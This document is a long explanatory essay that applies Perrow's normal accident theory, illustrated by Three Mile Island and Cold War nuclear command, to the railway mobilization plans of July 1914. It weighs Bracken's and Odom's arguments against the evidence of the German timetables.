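# The July 1914 Mobilizations and Normal Accident Theory

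## Perrow's theory and the crisis of July 1914

Normal accident theory is a sociological explanation of why some technologies fail disastrously. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, where he argued that accidents are inevitable, though rare, in any system whose parts affect one another in hidden ways and have no slack between them. In the July Crisis, over several weeks in the summer of 1914, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia turned into a war among the great powers of Europe. Each continental power had planned how to call up its army and send it to the frontier by train, and within about a week they put these plans into operation one after another. Perrow developed his concepts for reactors and chemical plants, and it is an open question whether they also describe the plans of 1914 or help to explain the war. It is also uncertain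 whether they apply to a newer case, the pipelines through which companies train, release and update AI models.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow studied organizations and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, had never thought about industrial accidents until a US government commission asked him to help investigate the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Until then he had explained most of what organizations do by power, but he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (Perrow, 2012) that he quickly decided something else was at work in this case.

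The plant moved heat in two loops. High-pressure water in a primary loop carried heat from the core to a secondary loop, where steam drove the turbine. At about four in the morning, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. The probable cause, according to Ohio University's *Book Review Normal Accidents*, a detailed summary of Perrow's book, was a false control signal caused by a leak of perhaps a cup of water. Emergency pumps started at once, but the valves in their path had been shut since maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed. Meanwhile, the reactor shut itself down, but the core kept giving off heat after the chain reaction stopped, and pressure in the primary loop rose. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, then failed to close. The control panel light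 showed it closed because the light registered only that the closing signal had been sent.

The stopped pumps, the shut valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light all fell within the first thirteen seconds. Much of what followed happened because the operators acted reasonably on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that they had no instrument for the water level around the core. They judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank in which a cushion of steam regulates the pressure of the primary loop. That level was rising. They had been trained never to let the tank fill up, since without the steam cushion a shock could burst the pipes, so they cut back the emergency cooling water while the core was losing coolant. Over 140 minutes about 32,000 gallons, a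 third of the coolant, escaped through the open valve. More than half of the core melted. That afternoon hydrogen exploded inside the containment building and produced half the pressure the building could withstand. Little radiation got out. The NRC estimates that the two million people living around the plant received on average about 1 millirem above the normal background, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

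Perrow emphasized how ordinary the failures were. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), he wrote that three of the four had happened before and that the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators would have coped easily with any one of them on its own.

The President's Commission on the Three Mile Island accident named inappropriate action by the operators as the major cause, while the NRC's consultants blamed the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, the emergency procedures and the training. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, sided with the consultants and went further, arguing that no instruction will be right every time because an operator has to decide about the emergency cooling water before he can know what kind of leak he is dealing with. The manufacturer issued new instructions after the accident, but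 they proved dangerous when operators at another plant followed them some months later, and the experts moved back towards the old ones. That episode is strong evidence for Perrow's view. The panel light is weaker evidence, because a light wired to the valve's real position would probably have ended the accident early, and its absence looks like a correctable design fault. Perrow's reply is that in an accident of this kind, the way failures interact matters far more than the particular trigger.

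There had also been warnings. At least eleven relief valves of this sort had failed at other plants, and in September 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake with the cooling water. Their reactor was running at about nine per cent of capacity and was not damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the firm that built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo was passed between departments, and the warning went out only after Three Mile Island, nineteen months after he wrote it. Perrow observed that a disturbance in one part of the plant reached the others at once, but that the plant had only loose ties to the rest of the industry, and "loose coupling muffles warnings". A plant can therefore be tightly coupled while the industry around it is not, so anyone who applies the term has to say where the system's boundary lies.

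### System accidents and component failure accidents

Perrow's theory rests mostly on two definitions. A component failure accident consists of one or more failures in a foreseeable sequence. System accidents, which he also calls normal accidents, "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". Both begin with a small failure. They differ in whether designers and properly trained operators could have anticipated what followed and understood it as it happened.

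Perrow's example of a component failure accident in a nuclear plant is the accident at the Fermi breeder reactor near Monroe, Michigan. A piece of zirconium sheet tore loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. The builders had added the sheet as a safety device at the insistence of an advisory committee, and it did not appear on any blueprint. Although the cause was unusual, the accident followed a single chain of events.

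System accidents are by far the rarer kind. Perrow used the word accident only for damage to a whole subsystem or more, and called anything smaller an incident. According to the Ohio University summary, he estimated that a tenth of the roughly 3,000 event reports US nuclear plants sent to the regulator each year described accidents, and that 5 or 10 per cent of those were system accidents, which works out at 15 to 30 a year.

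Perrow also kept the category of system accidents narrow. He excluded the Bhopal gas leak, the Challenger shuttle, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez because, in his judgement, designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes that they could have avoided. His short definition of 2012 is stricter still, requiring that "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and that the failures interact and cascade anyway. Three Mile Island does not fit this definition well, because Perrow thought that the people who ran the plant had not tried very hard. He argued that an accident would have happened sooner or later even if they had.

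### Coupling

Perrow attributed system accidents to interactive complexity, which lets small failures combine in ways nobody expects, and tight coupling, which spreads the result before anyone can intervene. He listed characteristics of each, including six for coupling.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A step cannot wait | A step can wait |
| Order | The sequence does not vary | Steps can change places |
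| Method | One way to reach the goal | Several ways |
| Slack in supplies, equipment and people | Little | Some |
| Buffers and redundancies | Only what the designers put in | Others turn up by good fortune |
| Substitutions | Few, and planned beforehand | Others turn up by good fortune |

A chemical reaction runs at its own pace, and the plant may have nowhere to store a half-finished product, so the next step cannot wait. Students have to take the introductory course in their major before the advanced one, but they can usually take their general requirements in any order. A car maker can contract out a subsystem or switch materials, but the operator of a hydroelectric dam can do neither. A loosely coupled factory can work badly for a while and throw away defective items, whereas a tightly coupled one has to run properly or stop.

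Tightly coupled systems also have buffers and substitutions, but someone must plan them in advance. Such a system can survive a failure that its designers foresaw and provided for. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise, as when a university finds a replacement for an absent teacher. The US government's patient-safety site PSNet, in its note on *Normal Accidents*, describes tight coupling only in terms of time, as a process that must finish within a certain period once it starts. This description covers delay well but omits method and substitution, which can be tightly constrained even without time pressure.

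### Interactive complexity

Perrow called a system complex when its parts could interact in unexpected or hidden ways; the number of parts mattered little. An assembly line may have thousands of parts, but they affect one another in an expected and visible order, which he called linear, and a breakdown in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. Even dangerous systems are mostly linear. The Ohio University summary suggests that a system becomes prone to system accidents when perhaps 90 per cent of its interactions are linear, rather than 99 per cent.

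- Proximity: parts that have no connection in the production process stand close together, so that one explosion can disable both.
- Common-mode connections: one part serves several others. When a heat exchanger between two subsystems fails, both go wrong together, and the operators face two sets of symptoms mixed up.
- Interconnected subsystems: a chemical plant may use the waste heat of one process to warm another, which saves fuel and creates a path for trouble.
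- Limited substitutions: specialized staff cannot easily stand in for one another or understand one another's work, and materials have to meet exact requirements.
- Feedback loops: an effect returns to its cause by an unfamiliar or unintended route.
- Multiple and interacting controls: changing one setting alters what another does.
- Indirect information: operators infer what they cannot observe, as the crew at Three Mile Island inferred the water level.
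- Limited understanding: the process works, but nobody fully knows why. Chemical reactions and turbulent flows are the usual examples.

Substitution appears on both lists, so the definitions of the two properties overlap, but in practice a system can have one without the other. A dam is tightly coupled and linear: when one component fails, others follow and nobody may be able to stop it, but people can understand what is happening. A university is complex and loosely coupled, with many unexpected interactions that people there tend to welcome. Only the combination of complexity and tight coupling produces normal accidents. That combination is one corner of a chart on which Perrow placed some two dozen kinds of system.

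The combination of tight coupling and complexity also places conflicting demands on whoever is in charge. Tight coupling calls for central control, since events move fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole, but complexity calls for discretion lower down, since only the people on the spot can make out a strange interaction of small faults. A 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* described this as a paradox that can be solved only by changing the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* accepts that Perrow saw real difficulties but finds him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about people's ability to deal with them.

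A more practical complaint is that the terms are vague. Sammarco, in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, repeats an earlier critic's charge that Perrow gave no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling, and describes two attempts to do better. In a study of petroleum refineries, Wolf built an index of complexity from the number of process units and the links between them, and found more fires, explosions and accidental releases at refineries that were complex and tightly coupled. Sammarco had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, and the more complex one was harder to predict, observe and use. Both results support Perrow, but neither the refinery index nor the lighting simulation transfers to an army, so anyone applying the theory to 1914 has to go through the two lists and argue each item.

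Perrow came to think that the theory suits single systems with fixed connections, such as one plant or one aircraft, which may have only loose ties to other systems. Many computers failed when the date changed to 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people, apparently including him, had thought.

### Mobilization and concentration

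Perrow's 1981 article already listed "military adventures" among the high-risk systems in which a normal accident could be catastrophic. The armies of 1914 were an older kind of system, made up of men, horses and trains.

The large continental armies relied on conscription. A young man served for two or three years, then went home but could be recalled as a reservist. In peacetime, therefore, an army kept only part of its wartime strength in barracks. Mobilization brought it up to full strength. Reservists reported to depots when summoned and drew uniforms and rifles, while officials collected horses and wagons from farms and businesses. Mobilization could be general, for the whole army, or partial, for the troops of certain military districts. The completed units then moved to their starting positions near a frontier, a stage called concentration.

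Both depended on the railways, mainly because of the distances and the amount to be moved. Infantry on the march covered twenty-odd kilometres a day and arrived tired, while a train could carry the same men that far in about an hour, along with their guns, ammunition, horses and fodder. Reservists also lived scattered across the country and had to reach their depots first. But a railway line could take only so many trains a day, and every unit needed its trains within the same few days, so the general staffs worked out the movements in peacetime and kept the timetables ready.

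### From the ultimatum to the British declaration of war

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot and killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, an entry in a scholarly encyclopedia of the war, describes him as one of a small group of conspirators. Austria-Hungary held Serbia responsible. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary, and France had been allied with Russia since 1892. No treaty obliged Britain to fight for France or Russia, but Britain was one of the guarantors of Belgian neutrality. The crisis proper began almost four weeks after the murder. The outline below mostly follows LibreTexts' *July Crisis*, with details from other accounts.

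- 23 July: At 6 pm Austria-Hungary delivered an ultimatum to Serbia, with 48 hours to reply. The French president and prime minister were just ending a state visit to Russia, and according to the Open University they did not get home until the 29th.
- 24 July: Russia began military preparations alongside its diplomacy. These came to include a "Period Preparatory to War", and the Western Front Association's *The July crisis, 1914* adds that the government made partial mobilization depend on what Austria-Hungary did next.
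- 25 July: Serbia accepted nearly all the demands. Austria-Hungary broke off diplomatic relations and announced a partial mobilization.
- 26 July: Britain proposed a conference to mediate. Germany and Austria-Hungary did not take it up.
- 28 July: Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, proposed a "Halt in Belgrade", under which Austrian troops would occupy the Serbian capital and go no further.
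- 29 July: The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, warned the German ambassador of a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. That night and the next day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, tried to restrain Vienna.
- 30 July: Tsar Nicholas II authorized general mobilization for the following day.
- 31 July: Russian general mobilization began, and Austria-Hungary ordered its own. Germany declared a state of imminent danger of war and gave Russia twelve hours to stop.
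- 1 August: Germany declared war on Russia. France and Germany ordered general mobilization.
- 2 August: German troops entered Luxembourg as part of their deployment plan, and Germany demanded passage through Belgium. The British cabinet agreed to protect the French coast and Belgian neutrality.
- 3 August: Germany declared war on France.
- 4 August: German troops invaded Belgium, and Britain declared war on Germany.

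The crisis lasted 37 days from the murder to the British declaration of war, according to SimpleStudy's *The July Crisis and the Decision for War*. Nearly all the military movement came at the end. According to the historian Gordon Martel, on the morning of 27 July, more than 36 hours after the deadline had passed, Austria-Hungary had announced its partial mobilization, but nobody had declared war or fired a shot, and no wider mobilization had begun. Eight days later, five great powers were at war.

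LibreTexts dates the partial mobilization of four Russian districts to 26 July, but in Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War* Sazonov tells the ambassador on 29 July that it will start the next day. The later date is correct for the mobilization itself, and the earlier one probably refers to the preparatory period. Historians agree much less about the exchanges between the monarchs and their generals from 29 July to 1 August, when the Tsar and the Kaiser each tried to hold back or redirect an army that was already receiving its orders.

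## The argument that the mobilizations were a tightly coupled system

Some of the leaders of 1914 later described the war as something that had happened to them. David Lloyd George, a member of the British cabinet that summer, said that they had all muddled into it. Wilhelm II, talking about Hitler in the 1930s, told an English visitor: "It will run away with him, as it ran away with me." The reviewer who retold these remarks in The New York Review of Books in January 1985 found the word "muddle" puzzling, because the general staffs had planned the opening of the war in great detail and it had unfolded as planned. One explanation is that leaders gave orders they thought were limited or precautionary, and those orders set off military plans they could not stop. Both men had an interest in this account because it lessened their blame, so the evidence for it has to come from the plans.

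### Bracken's ratchets

Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who had worked as a defence analyst, argued in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) that the mobilizations were a tightly coupled system. The book was published a year before Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Bracken repeated the argument some years later in an essay, *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. He adapted the essay from the book, in places changing little more than a stated number of years, so the two amount to one statement of the argument.

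Bracken argued that in the decade before 1914 the European powers built interlocking alerts and mobilization plans that political leaders could not control once they were triggered. The trigger was the decision to mobilize, which the murder in Sarajevo did not make inevitable. Thousands of orders then went out, and each army's alert reinforced the others. The alerts "acted like ratchets": each step brought Europe closer to war, and nothing in the system could reverse it. On this view, what a state does in a crisis depends more on institutions it built years earlier than on the character of the men in office.

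The ratchet is a stronger claim than tight coupling. Irreversibility is not among Perrow's six characteristics of tight coupling, and even a tightly coupled factory can stop. In Bracken's account the armies could not stop, and his essay does not fully explain why. Presumably they could not because a government that halted its trains while its neighbour's kept running would have grown relatively weaker each day. If so, the irreversibility came from the rivalry between states as much as from the timetables.

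Bracken was mainly worried about the nuclear forces of his own day. The United States and the Soviet Union had joined their warning systems to the command of their weapons, and he considered this shift from loose to tight coupling the greatest change in those forces in a generation. He defined tight coupling as a condition in which a disturbance in one part quickly grows and spreads through the whole. In 1979 an operator's mistake sent a message that the United States was under nuclear attack. Ten fighters took off from three bases, and missile and submarine bases automatically went to a higher level of alert. In 1980 a 46-cent computer chip failed and produced a similar message. Crews prepared about a hundred B-52 bombers for take-off, and the airborne command post of the US commander in the Pacific left Hawaii.

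People caught both errors in time. Bracken accepted that the system's many checks made war from a single fault very unlikely in peacetime, and he noted that American commands had safely handled about 1,500 false alarms between 1979 and 1982. He was worried about crises, because going on alert removes some of the checks and so tightens the coupling just when the two sides are watching each other most closely.

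Bracken also thought that American and Soviet forces had in some respects merged into a single system. In April 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The US Strategic Air Command raised the alert level at several bomber bases and eventually dispersed the aircraft to let the Soviets know that it had noticed. The submarines soon withdrew. In a crisis, Bracken argued, the dispersal might have looked like preparation for an attack. The other side would have taken precautions of its own, and these would have raised the alert level further. He compared this mutual reinforcement to the July crisis, writing that "it is precisely what happened in Europe in 1914".

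The 1978 episode does not fit the ratchet well, because the submarines pulled back after the American response instead of coming closer. Bracken could reply that the episode stayed below the threshold at which alerts start to drive one another. That may be right, but he had no nuclear case above the threshold, and 1914 is the essay's only example of a mutual alert that ended in war. His argument about nuclear forces therefore depends heavily on his reading of 1914, and the essay gives no details of any army's plan.

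Another of his examples illustrates an unanticipated interaction. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the British and French attack on Suez and the uprising in Hungary, four alarming reports came in together: unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet passing through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually swans, and the fighters were a much smaller escort bringing the Syrian president home from Moscow. The bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a long-scheduled exercise. An American general reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's operations plan, which at the time called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

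The false picture that made the Suez night dangerous is close to the pattern of Three Mile Island. In Bracken's account of 1914, one side's measures also prompted the other's, but the armies that alarmed their neighbours at the end of July really were mobilizing.

### Loosely coupled armies

Bracken's essay also contains a tension that matters more for Perrow's theory. He explained the danger of nuclear forces by contrasting them with conventional armies, navies and air forces, for which "the key to survival was loose coupling". A conventional commander could sacrifice part of a force to save the rest, but a nuclear commander cannot, because a single enemy submarine might destroy much of the bomber force or kill the national leadership. Nuclear forces therefore try to manage every small threat from the centre, with immediate warning and prearranged reactions. But the armies of 1914 were conventional,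 and if loose coupling kept such armies alive, it is odd to offer their mobilization as the forerunner of a tightly coupled system.

Separating assembly from fighting removes part of the difficulty. An army in battle has slack in Perrow's sense because it can lose a division, fall back and bring up reserves. The same army may have much less slack on its way to the frontier if every unit needs its train on its assigned day. Perrow's terms would then apply to the mobilization plan, which is in force for a few weeks, and much less to the army as a permanent organization. Bracken did not draw this distinction, but his argument does not rule it out.

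The system can also be defined as all of Europe's armies together rather than each army alone. Three Mile Island was a tightly coupled plant in a loosely coupled industry. Bracken's Europe may have been the reverse, a set of armies with some slack inside them but so closely linked that none could move without setting off the rest. This reading fits his essay better, because he compares 1914 to nuclear forces mainly in how the two sides' alerts fed each other.

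The trouble with this argument is that the armies' responses to one another depended on human decisions. News of a neighbour's measures reached a general staff or a foreign ministry, and a monarch or a cabinet then decided what to do. Two days passed between the Tsar's decision for general mobilization and the German declaration of war. That is very little time for diplomacy, but the German government used it to send an ultimatum and wait for the reply. The reviewer of Bracken's book estimated that the plans of 1914 took two or three days to unfold and that nuclear plans might take as little as twenty minutes, and regarded this as the main difference between the cases. Perrow, however, distinguishes loose from tight coupling in large part by the time available to intervene, so the cases differ in kind as well as in speed.

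### Odom and the rigid plan

Others had drawn the analogy with 1914 before Bracken wrote. Miles Kahler published an influential article about it in *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1979–80, and a few months later General William Odom discussed it in a seminar at Harvard. Odom was military adviser to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He had read Sidney Fay's *The Origins of the World War* (1928), and it had reminded him unpleasantly of American preparations for another world war. He told the seminar that military organizations in a crisis tend to do what they are organized to do, and that the longer he thought about how the Americans were organized, "the more it reminded me of 1914".

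The remark comes from the seminar's printed proceedings, by way of The New York Review of Books. According to *C3I* (Coakley 1991), a collection of extracts from the seminar, the speakers approved the text of their remarks before printing, so the remark was probably not offhand.

In the early 1970s the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), the American plan for nuclear war, gave a president facing a nuclear attack two basic choices. He could release 70 or 80 per cent of the country's nuclear megatonnage, or do nothing. Odom was troubled by the plan's rigidity, and his August 1978 memorandum to Brzezinski, *Follow-up Actions on Your SAC/NORAD Trip*, listed "SIOP rigidities" and the limited work on flexible planning among the main points to follow up. He later wrote the final draft of Presidential Directive 59, which aimed to give a president more prepared options.

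Odom's parallel with 1914 therefore concerns a single country whose leader has only an all-or-nothing plan, while Bracken's concerns two countries whose precautions provoke each other. Odom's remedy also assumed that planners could correct the fault in advance, which agrees with Perrow's observation that a tightly coupled system has only the substitutions designed beforehand. Bracken was less hopeful because he expected the command system to break down early, perhaps in the opening stages of an alert, and a president who has lost contact with his forces cannot choose among options.

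The Russian mobilization is the obvious case for Odom's version. In late July the Russian government considered calling up troops against Austria-Hungary alone, hoping to put pressure on Vienna without giving Germany a reason to join in. General Sergei Dobrorolski, head of the general staff's mobilization section, objected that a partial mobilization would produce too few troops for a war with Austria and would wreck any general mobilization that had to follow. The Tsar eventually accepted the argument. A Russian general whom the reviewer does not name compared mobilization to a clock mechanism that starts at the press of a button, after which "there is no going back".

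These statements are good evidence of what Russian staff officers believed and told the Tsar, but weaker evidence of what the railways could do. A staff that had spent years on one plan had its own reasons to resist changing it, and the Tsar would have faced the same choice if Dobrorolski had been persuasive but wrong.

### Perrow's theory and nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan brought Perrow's whole theory, not only the vocabulary of coupling, to the study of war. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examined accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear arsenal. Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* explains that Sagan set normal accident theory against high reliability theory, the view that good design and management can make even very hazardous technologies extremely safe. The two theories make conflicting predictions that researchers can test. High reliability theory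 predicts that backup devices make a system safer and that organizations learn from their mistakes. Perrow's theory predicts that backup devices add hidden interactions and encourage people to take risks, and that organizations learn little from their failures because they misreport them.

Sagan found that the American nuclear weapons complex had all the characteristics that Perrow's theory predicts. *Limits of safety* (1995), a conference abstract with the same title as the book, explains that redundant safety devices in a highly complex organization often produce hidden common-mode failures, that tight coupling spreads failures quickly, and that the parochial interests of the organization's members limit what it learns from accidents. Sagan concluded that his findings cast serious doubt on the assumption that a nuclear war could begin only if political leaders decided that it served their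 states' interests.

That conclusion resembles what people say about 1914, but it rests on different evidence. Sagan's cases involve things going wrong, such as faulty equipment and undisciplined crews, whereas Bracken conceded that nothing malfunctioned in 1914. Sagan's success in applying the theory to nuclear weapons therefore does not show, without further argument, that it applies to the mobilizations.

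Borrie mentions 1914 only as an example of surprise. Europe had gone a century without a war on the scale of Napoleon's, and an observer could easily have concluded that such wars were over. Bracken made a similar point, adding that the public felt most secure while the general staffs were working out their plans. He inferred that the war had been waiting to happen throughout the decade. But the years of peace are equally consistent with the plans having been harmless until somebody decided to use them.

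Sagan applied Perrow's theory systematically to nuclear weapons, and Bracken discussed coupling in 1914 without going through its characteristics one by one. Political scientists often cite the First World War in theories about rigid military routines, the subject of Levy's *Organizational Routines and the Causes of War* (1986), but no published study seems to have checked the mobilization plans against Perrow's two lists. The item-by-item test that follows is therefore original. It relies on historians' descriptions of the plans, and there is no earlier scoring to compare it with.

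### Four premises

The comparisons by Bracken and Odom, combined with the older view that leaders were at the mercy of railway timetables, yield an argument with four premises. Neither man set it out in this form.

1. Each army's plan allowed no delay and no change in the order of its steps.
2. Nobody could change or cancel one part of a plan without disrupting the rest.
3. The states' military measures set one another off in ways that their leaders did not foresee.
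4. The leaders therefore lost control, and war came without anyone having chosen it.

The claims about delay, order and alteration concern coupling within a single army, and they match rows in Perrow's table. They are matters of degree. A timetable might absorb a delay of six hours but collapse after one of two days, and a staff might be able to redirect some corps but not the whole army. Each claim depends on how much slack the plan had compared with how much the diplomats needed.

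The claim that the states' measures set one another off is evidence of interactive complexity only if people did not foresee the reactions. A reaction that everyone expects is linear in Perrow's terms, however quickly it comes. Bracken wrote that the alerts of 1914 had interacted in unanticipated ways, but an admiring reviewer judged that the chain from a quarrel in the Balkans to the invasion of Belgium, a thousand miles away, "was well understood at the time". Because of the alliances, the German staff expected to fight on two fronts and planned to defeat France first, by way of Belgium. If the reviewer is right, Europe in 1914 was tightly coupled but not interactively complex, and the outbreak of war was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, even if every timetable was as rigid as the generals claimed.

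The conclusion that leaders lost control does not follow from the other three claims alone. Leaders can have rigid plans, understand them, and still want a war. Herwig, in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, argues that small groups in each capital made a calculated choice to go to war. Bracken wrote in one place that, given the plans and firepower of the time, almost nothing else could have happened. In another he wrote that leaders still decide, but they choose between striking first and second rather than between war and peace. This milder claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only that the plans made waiting look more dangerous than attacking.

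The Harvard analyst Joseph Nye often made a different point, that the leaders of Europe would not have gone to war if a crystal ball had shown them what would follow. On that reading, they chose war, and chose badly, because they misjudged its consequences. The later regrets of Lloyd George and Wilhelm II fit Nye's explanation at least as well as Bracken's.

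## Delay, sequence and slack in the mobilization plans

The premise that no army's plan allowed any delay or change of sequence owes much to the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that railway timetables had imposed the war on the statesmen of Europe. He argued that once trains had left for the frontier, they had to continue to their destinations. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for the British National Archives, quotes Taylor and suggests that the railways may have been a catalyst for the war rather than its cause. The premise is easier to test than Taylor's conclusion because it concerns days, trains and spare capacity.

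A government could delay mobilization by putting off the first day or by stopping the movement after it had begun. Putting off the first day did no harm to a timetable. The Kaiser's order of 1 August, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization*, names 2 August as the first day of mobilization. The German staff counted every later step from that day, so the same timetable would have worked a week later. Postponement hurt a country only if its neighbours were moving in the meantime. A halt on the sixth day would have left loaded trains standing on the lines and half-assembled units at both ends. Perrow's criterion for tight coupling, that a step cannot wait, is about halts, whereas most of the famous warnings of July 1914 were about postponement.

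### The German timetable

The railway department of the German general staff drew up a military timetable and reviewed it every year. According to *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, part of an online history of the German army in 1914, 26 line commanders made sure the regional railway authorities could carry it out. The planners worked with a standard train of 110 axles and 600 tons, whose freight cars each held 40 men or eight horses. *Railroads During Mobilization-5*, from the same history, gives most of the steps in the table below.

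| Mobilization day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | 31 July | The first mobilization trains run when the government declares imminent danger of war |
| 1 | 2 August | A division seizes Luxembourg and its railways before dawn |
| 3 | 4 August | Ordinary civilian traffic stops; mobilization trains reach their peak, which lasts until day 5 |
| 4 | 5 August | Deadline for capturing the Belgian fortress of Liège |
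| 5 | 6 August | Concentration trains start in the evening |
| 14 | 15 August | Concentration ends |

The timetable listed 20,800 trains for mobilization. Concentration needed a further 165,000 closed freight cars and 60,000 flat ones. By 16 August the railways had brought forward about two million men. Weapons and Warfare, a popular website, gives only 11,000 trains, which probably covers concentration alone.

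An ordinary army corps with all its supply columns filled 6,010 cars, or about 140 trains. A reserve corps needed 85 trains and a cavalry division 31. The staff normally gave a corps 20 trains a day, so it took seven days to arrive, but some corps had priority and received 30 or 40. *The railways of August 1914* (2014) quotes the historian Barbara Tuchman, who counted 140 trains for each corps and another 140 for its supplies. Her total is hard to reconcile with the lower count, which already includes the supply columns. If she was right, each corps occupied its line for twice as long and the plan had much less slack. She also wrote that the schedule fixed the number of axles that would cross a given bridge at a given time.

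The staff set the average speed on main lines at 30 kilometres an hour to leave room for breakdowns and other delays. In the autumn of 1913 the railway department began to recalculate the whole timetable at 40 kilometres an hour to speed up mobilization. The new one was not ready in 1914, so the army went to war with more slack than its planners wanted.

The lines also had some slack. On double track a train could leave every 20 minutes, or 72 a day. *Railroads During Mobilization-5* states that 660 trains a day ran along each of the 13 double-track lines to the west, but that would mean one about every two minutes, so the figure must be the total for all 13. Each line then carried about 51 trains a day, roughly 70 per cent of what the 20-minute interval allowed. The military historian Martin van Creveld, whom Derrick quotes, put the capacity of a double line on the eve of the war at 60 trains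 a day, which would make the lines 85 per cent full. This margin was recent, since a double line had managed only 12 trains a day in 1870.

Troops from Pomerania and Silesia spent up to four days on their trains. A train travelling nonstop at 30 kilometres an hour would cover 2,880 kilometres in that time, more than twice the width of Germany, so these trains must have stood still for much of the journey. They spent some of that time stopped to feed men and water horses. Some may have been slack built into the schedule, but it could equally have been queueing on lines that had no slack left.

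The Rhine bridges had less slack. Trains crossed 15 of them at a combined rate of 563 a day, an average of 38 each, but the Hohenzollern bridge at Cologne reportedly carried one every ten minutes, or 144 a day, about a quarter of the total. The same account gives a figure of 2,150 trains crossing there between 2 and 8 August, which would have taken fifteen days at that rate, so one of the figures is wrong. A blocked line in the countryside would have delayed two or three corps, while a blocked bridge at Cologne might have delayed much of the right wing.

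The evidence for this is mostly second-hand. An Allied bombing raid destroyed the German Army Archive at Potsdam in the closing days of the Second World War (Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, *The Schlieffen Plan*, 2014). Some deployment plans survive, but nobody can now check the whole timetable.

### A one-day halt, worked through

Suppose that two corps, each needing 140 trains, have to use a line that carries 50 trains a day. The movement then takes 280 ÷ 50 = 5.6 days. Suppose also that the government stops all trains for one day at the end of the second day, when 100 have gone and 180 remain. All these figures are illustrative assumptions, though 50 and 140 are close to the German averages, and 60, the faster rate in the table, is van Creveld's estimate for a double line.

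| Case | Calculation | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| No halt | 280 ÷ 50 | 5.6 |
| One-day halt after day 2, then 50 trains a day | 2 + 1 + 180 ÷ 50 | 6.6 |
| One-day halt after day 2, then 60 trains a day | 2 + 1 + 180 ÷ 60 | 6.0 |
| One-day halt after day 4, then 60 trains a day | 4 + 1 + 80 ÷ 60 | 6.3 |

With no spare capacity, the halt delays the last train by a full day. If the line can run ten more trains a day afterwards, it moves the remaining trains in 6.0 days instead of 6.6, and the last one arrives less than ten hours late.

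The line can make up more time after an early halt than a late one, because more trains remain to be run. Running the remaining R trains at 60 a day instead of 50 saves R × (1/50 − 1/60), or R/300 days. With 180 trains left the saving is 0.6 of a day, and with 80 left it is about a quarter of a day. The line could therefore fully make up a twelve-hour halt after day 2. Making up a whole day at this rate would take 300 remaining trains, more than the two corps have in total. To finish on time after a full day's halt at that point, the line would have to run 69 trains a day, close to the limit of one every 20 minutes.

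This arithmetic understates the railway's difficulties in some ways. Empty cars had to return for the next load, so a stopped train would keep its cars from the units behind it, while men and horses would go on arriving at the depots. If every line in the country stopped for the same day, however, the order of the trains would not change, and the staff could in principle have moved every entry in the timetable one day later. A halt on one line would be harder to manage, because its corps would fall behind the neighbouring corps that were supposed to advance beside it. This suggests that a well-equipped railway could have managed a pause of half a day or a day, about as long as the ultimatums of that week allowed, though it does not settle what would have happened if a monarch had tried to stop his trains.

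### Why Liège could not wait

Germany's plan was nevertheless the most vulnerable to delay, only partly because of the railways. Two of the armies that were to defeat France had to pass through the narrow gap at Liège, in Belgium, where a ring of forts guarded an important railway junction. Van Evera's article on the military beliefs of the period, *The Cult of the Offensive* (1984), quotes a pre-war paper by Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff. Moltke thought that the advance through Belgium would hardly be possible without Liège, and that the attack on it could succeed only "if the attack is made at once", before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts. The Germans also wanted to capture the tunnels and bridges intact.

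The Belgians would start digging as soon as they mobilized, and they would mobilize as soon as Germany did, so the attackers could not wait for German mobilization to finish. Six infantry brigades went to an assembly area west of Aachen at peacetime strength and were to receive their reservists during the assault. Their deadline, the fourth day, fell before the first concentration train had left. Van Evera concludes that Germany planned to mobilize and attack at once and had no plan for mobilization alone. Few people in the government knew about the Liège part of the plan.

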